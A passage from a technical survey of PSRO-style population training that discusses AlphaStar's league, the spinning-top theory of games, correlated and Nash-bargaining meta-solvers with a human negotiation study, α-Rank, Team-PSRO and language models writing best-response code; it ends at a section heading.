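by deviating from the final result. Payoffs in Leduc span 26 chips, so δ = 0.5 gives a bound of at least 26 chips, as large as the whole range. The evidence for targeted exploration is therefore experimental. It includes three games with continuous movement, in which targeted exploration had about the same estimated exploitability as PSRO.

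In the poker tests, the program calculated replies from a model of the game estimated from the data, so those results do not show how well a neural network would learn from the same data. The method still needs a payoff table. With the settings from the first table in this section, halving the training would save about 1 million games out of 12 million, or 8%. It would save much more in a game where training takes up most of the computation.

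## The AlphaStar league in StarCraft II

DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) was the first program to reach the top league of human players in the video game StarCraft II. The PSRO survey by Bighashdel and colleagues counts it among the successes of algorithms "inspired by PSRO". *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) presents AlphaStar's training method, the league, as an extension of fictitious play and mentions PSRO in one sentence, as related work.

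In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and fight in real time. Each plays one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units, and sees only what is near their own units. A game lasts about ten minutes, with roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step.

A program that started with random moves would almost never discover how to build an army and use it well. Every AlphaStar agent therefore began by imitating 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. Imitation alone produced an agent that ranked above 84% of human players. The agents then improved through reinforcement learning, with a penalty for deviating from the imitation policy. The main agents also sometimes earned rewards for following a build plan taken from a human game.

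### Main agents and exploiters

Twelve agents trained at the same time for 44 days. Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. The program regularly saved frozen copies of the agents, called players, and the league held almost 900 players by the end.

| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Become the finished program | Find weaknesses in the main agents | Find strategies that beat the whole league |
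| **Opponents** | 35% current main agents, 50% all frozen players, 15% past main exploiters and old main agents it can no longer beat | Current main agents, or frozen copies of them when the current ones are too strong | All frozen players |
| **When a copy is frozen** | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
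| **Reset to the imitation policy** | Never | After every copy | After a copy, with probability 25% |

An exploiter does not have to be a good all-round player. A surprise attack that any prepared opponent could stop is still useful if it beats the main agent, because the main agent will keep playing a frozen copy of the exploiter until it learns the defence. Resetting the exploiter then lets it look for a different weakness. Nine of the twelve agents were exploiters, and each agent used the same amount of hardware, so three quarters of the hardware went to training opponents for the main agents.

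### Prioritised fictitious self-play

Fictitious play's equal weights waste games on opponents that the learner nearly always beats. Prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP) chooses opponents according to how well the learner does against them. If x(B) is agent A's win rate against frozen player B, then A meets B with probability

P(B) = f(x(B)) / Σ_C f(x(C))

where the sum runs over all the candidate opponents. The league used two versions of f:

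- f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ favours the hardest opponents, more strongly as p grows.
- f(x) = x(1 − x) favours opponents of about the same strength.

Suppose A has three possible opponents and p = 2.

| Opponent | A's win rate | Fictitious play | PFSP, hardest opponents | PFSP, similar opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| Even | 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| Hard | 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

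The default version favoured the hardest opponents. Main exploiters and struggling main agents used the other version, because an agent learns little from opponents that always win.

The default version also makes the agent play often against a rare but effective counter-strategy, even in a large league. If A wins 90% of its games against 99 players and none against one exploiter, fictitious play would give that exploiter 1% of the games, while PFSP with p = 2 would give it about half. Vinyals and colleagues describe this as a rough way to improve the agent's worst result instead of its average.

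### Differences from the PSRO loop

| Part of PSRO | Closest equivalent in AlphaStar |
|---|---|
| Population | Almost 900 frozen players |
| Payoff table | Estimated win rates, updated throughout training |
| Meta-strategy | A separate mix of opponents for each learning agent |
| Oracle | Reinforcement learning that, for main agents, never starts afresh |
| Final mixture | None: one main agent plays for each race |

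PSRO's usual solvers compute a mixture from the whole payoff table, including how the opponents do against one another. PFSP uses only the learner's own results, so the mixture changes as the learner improves. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023), which applied league training to simulated football, draws a similar distinction, with the main agent trying to beat everyone in the population rather than a subset chosen using game theory.

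AlphaStar's oracle differs even more from PSRO's. PSRO trains a policy against a fixed mixture, freezes it and then trains another. AlphaStar's main agents trained continuously for 44 days against changing opponents, and copies of them were frozen on a schedule, whether or not the agent had found a best response. Double oracle's convergence argument therefore does not apply, and Vinyals and colleagues do not prove an alternative. AlphaStar also learned from human games, which is not part of PSRO. Its results are better evidence for training against a varied population than for PSRO itself.

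### Results against human players

The final agents played 90 games on Battle.net, the game's official matchmaking system. About 90,000 players on its European server were active enough to have a rank.

| Race | Rating | Ranked players below it | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 99.93% | 25 of 30 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 99.86% | 18 of 30 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 99.76% | 18 of 30 |

All three ratings were in Grandmaster, the highest league. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts against players who had agreed to take part in the experiment, on four of the seven maps then in use. It had to move a camera around the map, as people do, and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds.

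These results do not show that AlphaStar was better than the best professionals. To check their rating method, Vinyals and colleagues applied it to Dario Wünsch, a professional player on their team, and got a rating of 6,334. In December 2018, a preliminary version had beaten Wünsch and another professional, Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each. But that version did not have to use the camera, could act more often, and played only one race on one map. Wünsch was also not playing his usual race.

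### Which parts of the training helped

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the method in a smaller setting, with one map, only Protoss-against-Protoss games and 10 billion training steps. They rated agents on an internal Elo scale, on which a program that never acts scores 0 and the game's "elite" built-in opponent scores 603. They measured forgetting by the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions.

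| Training method | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | 1,143 | 69% |
| PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half PFSP, half self-play | 1,540 | 71% |
| The same, with main exploiters | 1,693 | |
| The same, with both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | |

Self-play alone produced an agent nearly as strong as the half-and-half method did, but that agent lost the ability to beat some of its earlier versions. Exploiters added 284 points. Human data made a much larger difference, since the half-and-half method scored only 149 points without it.

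### Evidence about exploitability

Strong results on Battle.net are weak evidence of how far AlphaStar was from equilibrium, because its opponents did not know whom they were facing and could not practise against it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be under repeated play, and they do not report an exploitability figure for the final agents.

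The AlphaStar paper reports relative population performance, the expected score when two leagues play each other using their equilibrium mixtures. It rose from 6% with main agents alone to 35% when main exploiters were added, and to 62% when league exploiters were added as well. This suggests that exploiters made the league harder to beat, but the measure covers only strategies that one of the two leagues had found.

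In the full league, the main agents beat a growing share of 17 test strategies that they had not trained against, and the league's equilibrium consisted mostly of recent players, so training did not seem to be cycling through the same strategies. Vinyals and colleagues also counted rock-paper-scissors cycles among the Protoss players, in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. About 3 million cycles included an exploiter, compared with about 200 among main agents alone.

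The main exploiters also became less successful over time, which Vinyals and colleagues take as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. But the exploiters may have been too weak to find the remaining flaws. Huang, Wu and colleagues rebuilt the AlphaStar league in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023) and found that its exploiters gradually lost the ability to counter the main agent. They also point to published replays in which Grandmaster players easily beat the original AlphaStar with a cannon rush, an early attack that uses turrets built near the opponent's base. DeepMind's test strategies had included a cannon rush, so passing that test did not ensure that AlphaStar could defend against human versions of the attack.

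Huang and colleagues proposed ROA-Star, a league that gives some exploiters a specific build plan. Some of these exploiters refine the main agent's best plans, and others learn plans that it carries out badly. ROA-Star also trains agents to predict what the opponent is building and rewards them for scouting. After ten days of training on equal hardware, the researchers tested both main agents against all the players in both leagues.

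| | Rebuilt AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Win rate against its worst opponent | 1% | 44% |

The rebuilt AlphaStar won 70% of its games overall but only 1% against one opponent, so it was close to the highest possible exploitability. The strongest opponent found against ROA-Star won 56% of games, not far above the 50% maximum expected against an equilibrium strategy, but a stronger search might find an opponent that wins more often. The rebuilt AlphaStar had far less training than the original, so we can't infer from its result how exploitable the original was.

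After 50 days of training, ROA-Star played 20 games against each of three players who ranked between 19th and 39th among Protoss professionals. Huang and colleagues encouraged the players to look for weaknesses. ROA-Star won 10, 12 and 10 games, and its win rate fell as the players learned more about it. Its 32 wins in 60 games are closer to parity with these players than to the superhuman play Huang and colleagues claim. All the games were Protoss against Protoss on one map.

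### The spinning-top account

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) tried to explain why some games need a population and others do not. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the number of strategies that beat one another in cycles. Very weak and very strong players have few distinct styles, while mid-level players have many.

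The game with rock, paper, scissors and a joker that beats all three has two levels. A learner that must beat only rock may find paper, which is no stronger overall. If the population contains rock, paper and scissors, only the joker beats every member, so the learner has to move up. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that, in general, a new policy moves up if it beats every member of a population that covers a whole level. The population therefore has to be large for the wide levels in the middle of the spinning top but can be small for the narrow levels near the tip. Learning from human games also reduces the population required, because training starts higher up.

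They also prove that many games contain extremely long cycles of strategies. In Go, each player can fill their own half of the board in any of 180! orders, enough to send about 1,000 bits of information. The players can use these opening moves to tell each other which strategies they are using, then win or lose on purpose according to a prearranged table. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Nobody plays like this, so the proof does not show that such cycles hinder ordinary learning.

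To study the shape of games, Czarnecki and colleagues built about 1,000 players for each of eight small board games, using search programs of different strengths, some of which tried to lose. They sorted the players into levels by repeatedly finding an equilibrium among the remaining players and removing the players it included. The middle levels were the widest. In simulated training on these players, small populations cycled among strategies, but those above a critical size reached the strongest strategies in almost every experiment.

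The data for the ninth game, StarCraft II, came from AlphaStar's own league. Czarnecki and colleagues caution that the shape of these data may reflect the training process more than the game. Early players look as if they were trying to lose, because every later player trained to beat them. The data are therefore not independent evidence that StarCraft needs a league.

*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) avoids this problem by using records of human games. It found the same shape, with cycles most common at ratings of about 1300 to 1700, well below master level. But the account does not fit Colonel Blotto, where the levels keep widening as skill increases because strong play has to mix over more and more strategies. Kuhn poker looks similar. In such games, a large population may be just as necessary at the top. The theory also does not specify how large a population to use, since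 finding the width of a level requires searching the whole game.

### Later league-trained systems

The computation required was an obstacle for researchers who tried to reproduce the league. *TStarBot-X* (2020) reports that a single period between exploiter resets would have taken more than ten days with as many steps as AlphaStar used. Shorter periods give a newly reset exploiter less time to catch up with a main agent that never resets.

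Later systems often kept the varied opponents and left out the exploiters. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained racing drones against their own past versions and a fixed pool of policies trained in other ways. In 64,000 simulated four-drone races, this method had the highest completion rate of those compared, and its average lap took 4.96 seconds, compared with 5.06 for fictitious play. Drones trained alone were slightly faster and won the most races, but they crashed in most races. In real races, the league-trained drones finished ahead of a five-time Swiss champion almost every time.

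*Alpha-Kitten* (2026) used a league for a card game with hidden information. Keeping fixed outside opponents in training lowered an agent's rank within the league but made it the strongest against every outside opponent tested. Three reasonable ways of ranking the agents each produced a different winner, so a high rating within a league may not carry over to other opponents.

Other programs have reached a very high level without a league, including Ataraxos in Stratego. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) used plain self-play for a real-time strategy game with hidden information. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It also ranked first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ladder. Generals.io is much simpler than StarCraft,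 and the researchers did not train a league for comparison, but the longer series gave a strong human many chances to find any weakness left by self-play.

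## Negotiation and other games beyond two-player zero-sum

Preparing for the worst opponent works in poker and Stratego, but not in a negotiation, where both sides lose if they fail to agree. Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, used PSRO to train bargaining agents and had people negotiate with them for money. Their work and several other versions of PSRO address problems that don't arise in two-player zero-sum games.

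### Equilibria that do not fit together

Suppose two friends want to meet at one of two cafés but cannot contact each other. Both prefer café A.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Meeting at A and meeting at B are both equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each friend goes to A with probability one quarter and earns 0.75 on average. Exploitability is zero in all three, so it does not distinguish the best one from the others. If both friends start with B, double oracle stops in the first round, because B is the best response to B.

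Strategies from different equilibria may also fail when combined, which cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game. If one friend follows the A equilibrium and the other follows the B equilibrium, they never meet and both earn 0.

Even a unique equilibrium can be a poor goal. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a prisoner's dilemma in which the total payoff is 2 at the only equilibrium and 6 under mutual cooperation. A designer who asks only for an equilibrium in this game therefore gets the worse outcome.

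### Payoff tables for many players

Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum payoff table is computationally hard in the worst case. The table also has Kⁿ cells for n players with K policies each, so it soon becomes too large to fill.

| Players | Cells with 10 policies each | Cells with 30 policies each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 900 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 27,000 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 24,300,000 |

Li, Lanctot and colleagues simulated 200 games per cell for bargaining. At that rate, the largest of these tables would take nearly 4.9 billion games. In a symmetric game, where all the players have the same options and payoffs, only the number of players using each policy matters, so five players with 30 policies would need 278,256 different cells.

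The ADIDAS solver avoids storing the payoff table by sampling only the payoffs it needs. It starts with uniform play and gradually makes the players more responsive to payoffs, which leads to a single equilibrium in almost every game. Li, Lanctot and colleagues compared 16 solvers on 12 small games and suggest that ADIDAS may be one of the safest choices for long runs. They also found that the oracle can matter a great deal. In three-player Leduc poker, exploitability was about a tenth as high with exact best responses as with responses from reinforcement learning.

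### Traffic lights and correlated equilibrium

Two drivers approach a junction, and each can go or wait. A driver who goes alone gets a payoff of 1, and a driver who waits gets 0. If both go, they crash and each gets −10.

| | Go | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Go** | −10, −10 | 1, 0 |
| **Wait** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Two of the three Nash equilibria each favour one driver every time. In the third, each driver goes with probability 1/11. On average, they crash in one of every 121 meetings, both wait in 100 of them, and earn 0.

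A traffic light that picks one driver at random does better, earning each driver 0.5 on average. Neither has a reason to disobey it, because a driver with a green light would give up 1 by waiting and one with a red light would crash by going.

The light produces a correlated equilibrium. A trusted device draws a combination of choices from a distribution σ that everyone knows, and tells each player only their own part. For every recommendation a and every alternative a′, no player can gain by switching:

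Σ_b σ(a, b) [ u(a′, b) − u(a, b) ] ≤ 0

Here b is the other players' choices and u is the player's own payoff. Coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker requirement, in which players must decide whether to follow the device before they hear its recommendation. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. The conditions are linear, so a linear program can find a correlated equilibrium efficiently relative to the size of the table, but the table has Kⁿ cells.

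A game usually has many correlated equilibria, so a solver needs a rule for choosing one. Marris, Muller and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers*, choose the one with the highest Gini impurity:

1 − Σ σ(a, b)²

This quantity is larger when the probability is spread more evenly. Exactly one correlated equilibrium maximises it, and a standard quadratic program finds it.

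The rule is more useful for training than for directing traffic. At the junction, it lets each driver go alone about 33% of the time, makes both wait 31% of the time and causes a crash 3% of the time, for an average payoff of 0. A stricter version, which makes disobeying reduce a driver's payoff as much as possible, gives the fair traffic light. But an even spread is useful during training because new policies meet a wider range of opponents.

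### Joint PSRO

Joint PSRO, from the same paper, replaces the players' separate mixtures with one distribution over combinations of policies. It has two versions:

- To find a coarse correlated equilibrium, each player trains one reply to the other players' joint behaviour.
- To find a correlated equilibrium, each player trains a separate reply for every policy that the device might recommend to them. Each reply trains against what the others do when the device makes that recommendation.

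With exact best responses, each version converges to its kind of equilibrium for the same reason double oracle does, although this can take exponential time.

Marris and colleagues also used exact best responses, so their experiments do not show how well Joint PSRO works when the responses are learned by reinforcement learning. In three-player Kuhn poker, several solvers reached a coarse correlated equilibrium to within numerical error. In a trading game, two players each hold a hidden item, exchange one message and must then request matching trades. Solvers that computed exact coarse correlated equilibria reached the highest possible payoff in this game, while the usual PSRO solvers did not.

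A correlated equilibrium is also hard to use in practice because the players must agree on the distribution in advance and have a device they trust to draw from it. A traffic light serves as that device at a junction, but two strangers negotiating have no equivalent.

### Deal or No Deal

Deal or No Deal is much like the bargaining game that Konicki and colleagues used, but without outside offers. The items are books, hats and basketballs, and a pool might contain one book, two hats and three balls. The whole pool is worth 10 to each player, and both earn 0 if they do not agree within ten turns.

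| | Value of a book | Value of a hat | Value of a ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| **Player 2** | 1 | 0 | 3 |

If player 1 takes the book and the hats and player 2 takes the balls, they earn 10 and 9. If they split each type of item as evenly as they can, with player 1 getting the book, a hat and a ball, they earn only 7 and 6. To find the better deal, each player has to work out what the other wants.

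The game has roughly 13 trillion information states for the player who moves first. Li, Lanctot and colleagues trained their agents without human data.

### A best response that looks ahead

Their oracle, Generative Best Response, combines reinforcement learning with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that chooses a move by simulating many possible continuations. Programs such as AlphaZero use it in chess and Go, where both players see the whole board. In bargaining, the search also needs to guess the opponent's values. At each turn, it repeats these steps 300 times:

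1. A neural network guesses the opponent's values from the player's own values and the offers so far.
2. The program draws an opponent policy from the meta-strategy, favouring policies that would have made those offers if the guess were right.
3. It simulates the negotiation against that policy until it reaches a position it has not yet explored, where a second network estimates the final payoff.
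4. It adds the result to the running average for each of the player's moves along the way.

The agent then makes the move that the search tried most often. To balance promising moves against neglected ones, the search picks the move with the highest value of

average result + c × p × √N / (n + 1)

where n is how often it has tried the move, N is the total number of tries in that position, p is a third network's estimate of how good the move is, and c controls the amount of exploration.

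Step 2 lets the agent adapt during a negotiation. Suppose the meta-strategy gives equal probability to a tough and a generous bargainer, and the opponent makes an offer that the tough one would make 80% of the time and the generous one 20% of the time. The agent then assigns an 80% probability to the opponent being the tough bargainer.

The guessing network learns from training games, in which the program has access to both players' values. For each type of item, the network predicts a value between 0 and 10, and the program adjusts these predictions so that the pool is worth 10. Earlier search methods calculated the probability of every possible hidden state, which takes too long in many large games.

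In tests against three fixed opponents, the learned guesses were at first about as useful as random ones, but eventually worked about as well as knowing the exact probabilities. Against the strongest opponent, ordinary reinforcement learning without search still did worse after 20,000 training games than a search that guessed at random. But each player in Deal or No Deal has only 142 possible sets of values, few enough to calculate the exact probabilities, so the experiment does not test the network in the much larger games it is meant for.

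### The Nash bargaining solution as a training target

For negotiation, Li, Lanctot and colleagues proposed a meta-strategy based on the Nash bargaining solution. This is the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over having no deal:

Πᵢ (uᵢ − dᵢ)

where uᵢ is player i's payoff and dᵢ is what they get without an agreement. In Deal or No Deal, dᵢ is 0. Giving the book in the example to player 1 produces 10 × 9 = 90, while giving it to player 2 produces 6 × 10 = 60.

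The product is higher when the total payoff is larger and when it is split more evenly. Payoffs of 7 and 7 have a higher product (49) than 9 and 5 (45), but a lower one than 10 and 5 (50), where the total is higher. Measuring one player's payoff in different units does not change the solution, but it can change which outcome has the highest total.

To solve the restricted game, the program maximises the sum of logarithms, Σᵢ log(uᵢ − dᵢ), over joint distributions of policies. Each step moves the probabilities in the direction that increases this sum fastest, then adjusts them so that they still form a valid distribution. If every deal is better than no deal by at least some fixed amount, the error after T steps is at most proportional to 1/√T. This bound also grows with the square root of the number of policy combinations, so it is much weaker with many players.

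The solution need not be an equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma, it selects mutual cooperation, although either player would gain by defecting. One can instead use it to choose among correlated equilibria, and at the junction it would select the fair traffic light.

The researchers tested the solver on Colored Trails, a three-player game in which two players offer trades of coloured chips to a third, who can accept one offer. The players then spend chips to move towards a flag. Five of the six solvers that came closest to the Pareto frontier (the outcomes where nobody can gain unless someone else loses) used the Nash bargaining solution. In Sheriff, a game about smuggling and bribes, these solvers also achieved higher total payoffs than most, but regret matching and projected replicator dynamics reduced exploitability more.

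### Negotiating with people

For the human study, the team trained more than 100 agents with different solvers and search goals. These goals were to maximise the agent's own payoff, the total payoff, the Nash product, or its own payoff with a penalty for inequality. The team then ran a simulated tournament and chose two competitive agents, as well as the most cooperative agent and the fairest agent. They added a fifth agent trained by ordinary self-play, without PSRO or search.

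The 346 participants, recruited online, earned a base fee plus 10 cents per point. Of these, 217 played 483 games with each other and 129 played 547 games with the agents. Each person in the agent group was meant to play each of the five agents once.

| Opponent | Person's average points | Opponent's average points | Average of the two | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent | 5.86 | 6.50 | 6.18 | 38.1 |
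| Competitive agent 1 | 5.14 | 5.49 | 5.30 | 28.1 |
| Competitive agent 2 | 6.00 | 5.54 | 5.76 | 33.1 |
| Cooperative agent | 6.71 | 6.17 | 6.44 | 41.4 |
| Fair agent | 7.39 | 5.98 | 6.69 | 44.2 |
| Another person | 6.93 | 6.93 | 6.93 | 48.0 |

The Nash product for pairs of people is the square of their average score. When people played with the fair agent, the average of the two scores was close to that of human pairs, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (6.34 to 7.01 for pairs with the agent, 6.72 to 7.14 for human pairs). This supports the team's claim that the fair agent creates about as much total value as a human partner. But the agent earned about a point less than people earned with each other, while its human partners earned slightly more.

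The agents chosen for competitiveness earned the least for themselves when negotiating with people, although they had done well in a tournament against other programs. The self-play agent earned the most, but its lead over the cooperative agent is within the margin of error. When the self-play agent negotiated with a copy of itself, each side averaged only 4.85.

People reached a deal in 99.8% of games with each other and 96.2% of games with agents. These figures exclude games that exceeded the two-minute limit, 6% of those between people and 15% of those with agents. The agents waited about ten seconds before each move to imitate human timing, which may have contributed to their higher rate of timeouts.

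The study cannot show how much PSRO itself contributed, because the self-play agent lacked both the population and the search. It also does not test the Nash bargaining solution as a meta-strategy, because the fair and cooperative agents used the Nash product only as the goal of their search. The fair agent trained against correlated equilibria chosen by the Gini rule, and the cooperative agent trained against uniform mixtures.

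### Training replies to value the other side

The search goals in the human study changed what each new policy tried to achieve. Wang and Wellman (2024), in *Generalized Response Objectives for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, tested this idea separately from search. In ordinary PSRO, a reply maximises its own payoff u. They tried objectives that also include the other player's payoff v, with a weight α between 0 and 1:

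- **Welfare:** αu + (1 − α)v
- **Nash product:** αu + (1 − α)uv
- **Equality:** αu − (1 − α)|u − v|

These objectives apply only while a policy trains. The payoff table still contains the players' real payoffs, and the final result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of that table. The objectives are meant to add policies to the population that make better equilibria possible.

This made a large difference in a bargaining game where each player has private values and a fallback payoff. All four versions in the table used a Nash solver.

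| Training objective | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 4.26 | 4.95 | 9.21 |
| Equality | 5.56 | 5.83 | 11.39 |
| Welfare | 9.24 | 3.44 | 12.68 |
| Nash product | 7.82 | 6.11 | 13.93 |

The Nash product raised the total by about half and left both players better off. The welfare objective also raised the total, but it left player 2 worse off than under the ordinary objective, which the total alone doesn't show. The welfare objective worked best with α = 0.8, which weights the replying player's own payoff four times as heavily as the other player's.

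Wang and Wellman checked the high-welfare outcomes from the Nash-product and welfare objectives by training new replies, and found gains of only around 0.01. The outcomes therefore seem close to equilibrium in the full game, although a stronger learner might find larger gains.

They also tested a computer security game between an attacker and a defender, using a sample of 125 strategies. With the welfare objective, the defender's average payoff rose from −56.67 to −13.43 and the attacker's from 27.50 to 53.43, so their interests were less opposed than they appeared.

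*Explicit Exploration for High-Welfare Equilibria in Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Gu and Wellman, 2025) guides training with examples instead of a new payoff formula. The method builds a policy that imitates behaviour with high total payoffs, then trains each response to do well for itself while staying similar to that policy. It tended to find better equilibria than ordinary PSRO in a bargaining game and a social dilemma, without extra simulation. Konicki and colleagues instead guide bargaining by training against equilibria that do not rely on empty threats.

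None of these methods can find a good equilibrium if the game doesn't have one. In the version of the Traveler's dilemma that Wang and Wellman discuss, two players each choose a number from 1 to 5. They earn 6 each if both choose 5, but a player who switches to 4 earns 7 and leaves the other with 3. Each best response is one number lower than the opponent's choice, until both choose 1 and earn 2 each. A designer might prefer that both choose 5, since either player could gain only 1 by deviating.

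*Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) studies this tradeoff between stability and welfare. In one example, allowing exploitability of 0.1 raises welfare from 0.4 to 1.0.

### Ranking by evolution

Another way to avoid choosing among Nash equilibria is to use a different solution concept, such as α-Rank. α-Rank treats each combination of policies as a node in a graph, with an arrow from one node to another if a single player can get a higher payoff by switching policy. A random walk follows the arrows, with a small chance of moving against them, and α-Rank scores each combination by the share of time the walk spends there in the long run. These shares are unique and can be computed by solving a system of linear equations.

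The walk spends nearly all its time in groups of points that it can enter but cannot leave by following the arrows. PSRO should therefore find the policies that make up these groups. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* shows that ordinary best responses may miss them, even in a symmetric zero-sum game. With numbers filled in, its example looks like this:

| | A | B | C | D | X |
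|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | −10 | 1 | 10 | −0.1 |
| **B** | 10 | 0 | −100 | 1 | −0.1 |
| **C** | −1 | 100 | 0 | −10 | −0.1 |
| **D** | −10 | −1 | 10 | 0 | −0.1 |
| **X** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

X beats every other policy, so the walk ends at X. Starting from C, PSRO adds D, A and B in turn. α-Rank then gives A and B a weight of one third each, and C and D one sixth each. C earns about 31 against this mixture, because it wins 100 against B, while X earns only 0.1. The best response is C, which is already in the population, so PSRO stops without finding X.

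The difficulty is that best responses depend on the size of a gain, while the arrows depend only on whether there is one. The paper therefore introduces a preference-based best response, which maximises the probability of an improvement:

score(s) = Σᵢ πᵢ × [1 if playing s in combination i would earn the player more, otherwise 0]

where πᵢ is the weight of combination i. In the symmetric example, this is simply the probability of beating a policy drawn from the mixture. X scores 1 and the next best policy, B, scores 1/2, so PSRO adds X.

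With this oracle, PSRO always reaches the right group in two-player symmetric games, though it may find only part of that group. In games with more players or different roles, it can still get stuck. PSRO is guaranteed to find a whole group only if the oracle always returns a new policy with a positive score when one exists.

In random games with four or five players, the new oracle found the right combinations more often than ordinary best responses did. In most runs, either more than 95% or less than 5% of the combinations the run settled on belonged to the full game's final groups.

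Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises average payoff, so it does not generally produce this kind of response. The two goals coincide in some cases, such as symmetric two-player games with only wins and losses. Outside zero-sum games, the relationship between α-Rank and Nash equilibrium is also unclear, so a population that suits one may not suit the other.

### Treating a team as one player

Some games with many players, such as bridge and football, have only two sides. Teammates share a payoff, and the other team gets its negative. McAleer, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Team-PSRO for Learning Approximate TMECor in Large Team Games*, treat each team as a single player whose policies are complete plans for all its members. This restores the two-player zero-sum structure, which guarantees that any equilibrium strategy for one team forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for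 the other.

The method assumes that teammates can agree on a shared random plan before the game but cannot communicate during it, except through their moves. An equilibrium under these rules is called a team-maxmin equilibrium with a coordination device (TMECor).

The shared plan can help the team win more often. Suppose two teammates each choose left or right, and win if they match and the opponent fails to guess their choice. They win half the time if they secretly toss one coin to set both choices. If they toss separate coins, they win only a quarter of the time, and no other way of randomising independently guarantees more.

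Team-PSRO follows the usual loop, but the oracle trains all the members of a team together. A network that evaluates their play receives every teammate's private information during training, but each player uses only their own during the game. If the team responses are exact, the method ends at a TMECor, but finding such a response is intractable in the worst case. The number of joint plans is also exponential in the size of the game.

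After ten rounds of training for a team of two, Team-PSRO has ten pairs of policies. A version called Mix-and-Match pairs each of the first member's ten policies with each of the second member's, which gives 100 pairs without further training. If both teams do this, the payoff table grows from 100 cells to 10,000, so the method makes sense when simulation takes much less time than training.

With exact best responses, Team-PSRO converged in small versions of Kuhn poker and liar's dice. With reinforcement learning, Team-PSRO and its Mix-and-Match variant both beat self-play in simulated football, and Mix-and-Match did better than the basic algorithm. The football results only compare the programs with each other, so they do not show how close either algorithm came to equilibrium.

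*Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games* (2024) argues that applying PSRO directly to large teams is infeasible. Sequential PSRO, from *Leveraging Team Correlation for Approximating Equilibrium in Two-Team Zero-Sum Games* (2024), makes the team's best response easier to learn by having teammates update their policies one after another. In theory, each update improves the team's payoff, but the updates can still stop before reaching the best joint plan. In the café game, two teammates who both start at B would stay there, since neither can improve the result by moving alone.

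## Language models that write the best response as code

PSRO works with any procedure that finds good replies, so reinforcement learning is optional. The bargaining agents had already combined it with tree search. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (CSRO), Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) replace reinforcement learning with a language model that reads about the opponents and writes a program to beat them. They tested CSRO on repeated versions of rock-paper-scissors and Leduc poker.

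### From the opponents' code to a new program

Each policy in CSRO is a Python program that receives what a player can observe and returns a move. It can store information, so it can adapt to an opponent during a match. Both games are symmetric, so one population serves both players. CSRO follows the usual PSRO loop for 20 rounds, but produces each new policy in three steps:

1. Assemble a prompt with the rules of the game, the functions the program must contain and information about the opponents in the equilibrium mixture.
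2. Ask the language model for a program that beats this mixture.
3. Play the new program against the mixture, use its score to guide revisions, and add the final version to the population.

The prompt can include the opponents' source code or a language model's summaries of it. To keep prompts short, some versions of CSRO include only the five most probable opponents, while others include only those above a minimum probability. The five-opponent limit generally worked better. Hennes and colleagues suspect that the equilibrium often puts nearly all its weight on the newest program, so a minimum probability leaves only one opponent in the prompt.

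They tried three ways of producing the reply:

- **Zero-shot:** CSRO accepts the first program the model writes.
- **Linear refinement:** if the program loses to the mixture on average, the model revises it up to ten times. CSRO keeps a revision only if it scores higher, and stops once the program breaks even.
- **AlphaEvolve:** the evolutionary system that Li and colleagues used to design solvers rewrites many programs in parallel, favouring those with high scores.

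Linear refinement only requires a new program to break even against the equilibrium, so it filters out losing replies but does not search for the best one. In a symmetric zero-sum game, even a copy of a program the equilibrium already uses would pass, because every such program breaks even against it.

### A program for repeated rock-paper-scissors

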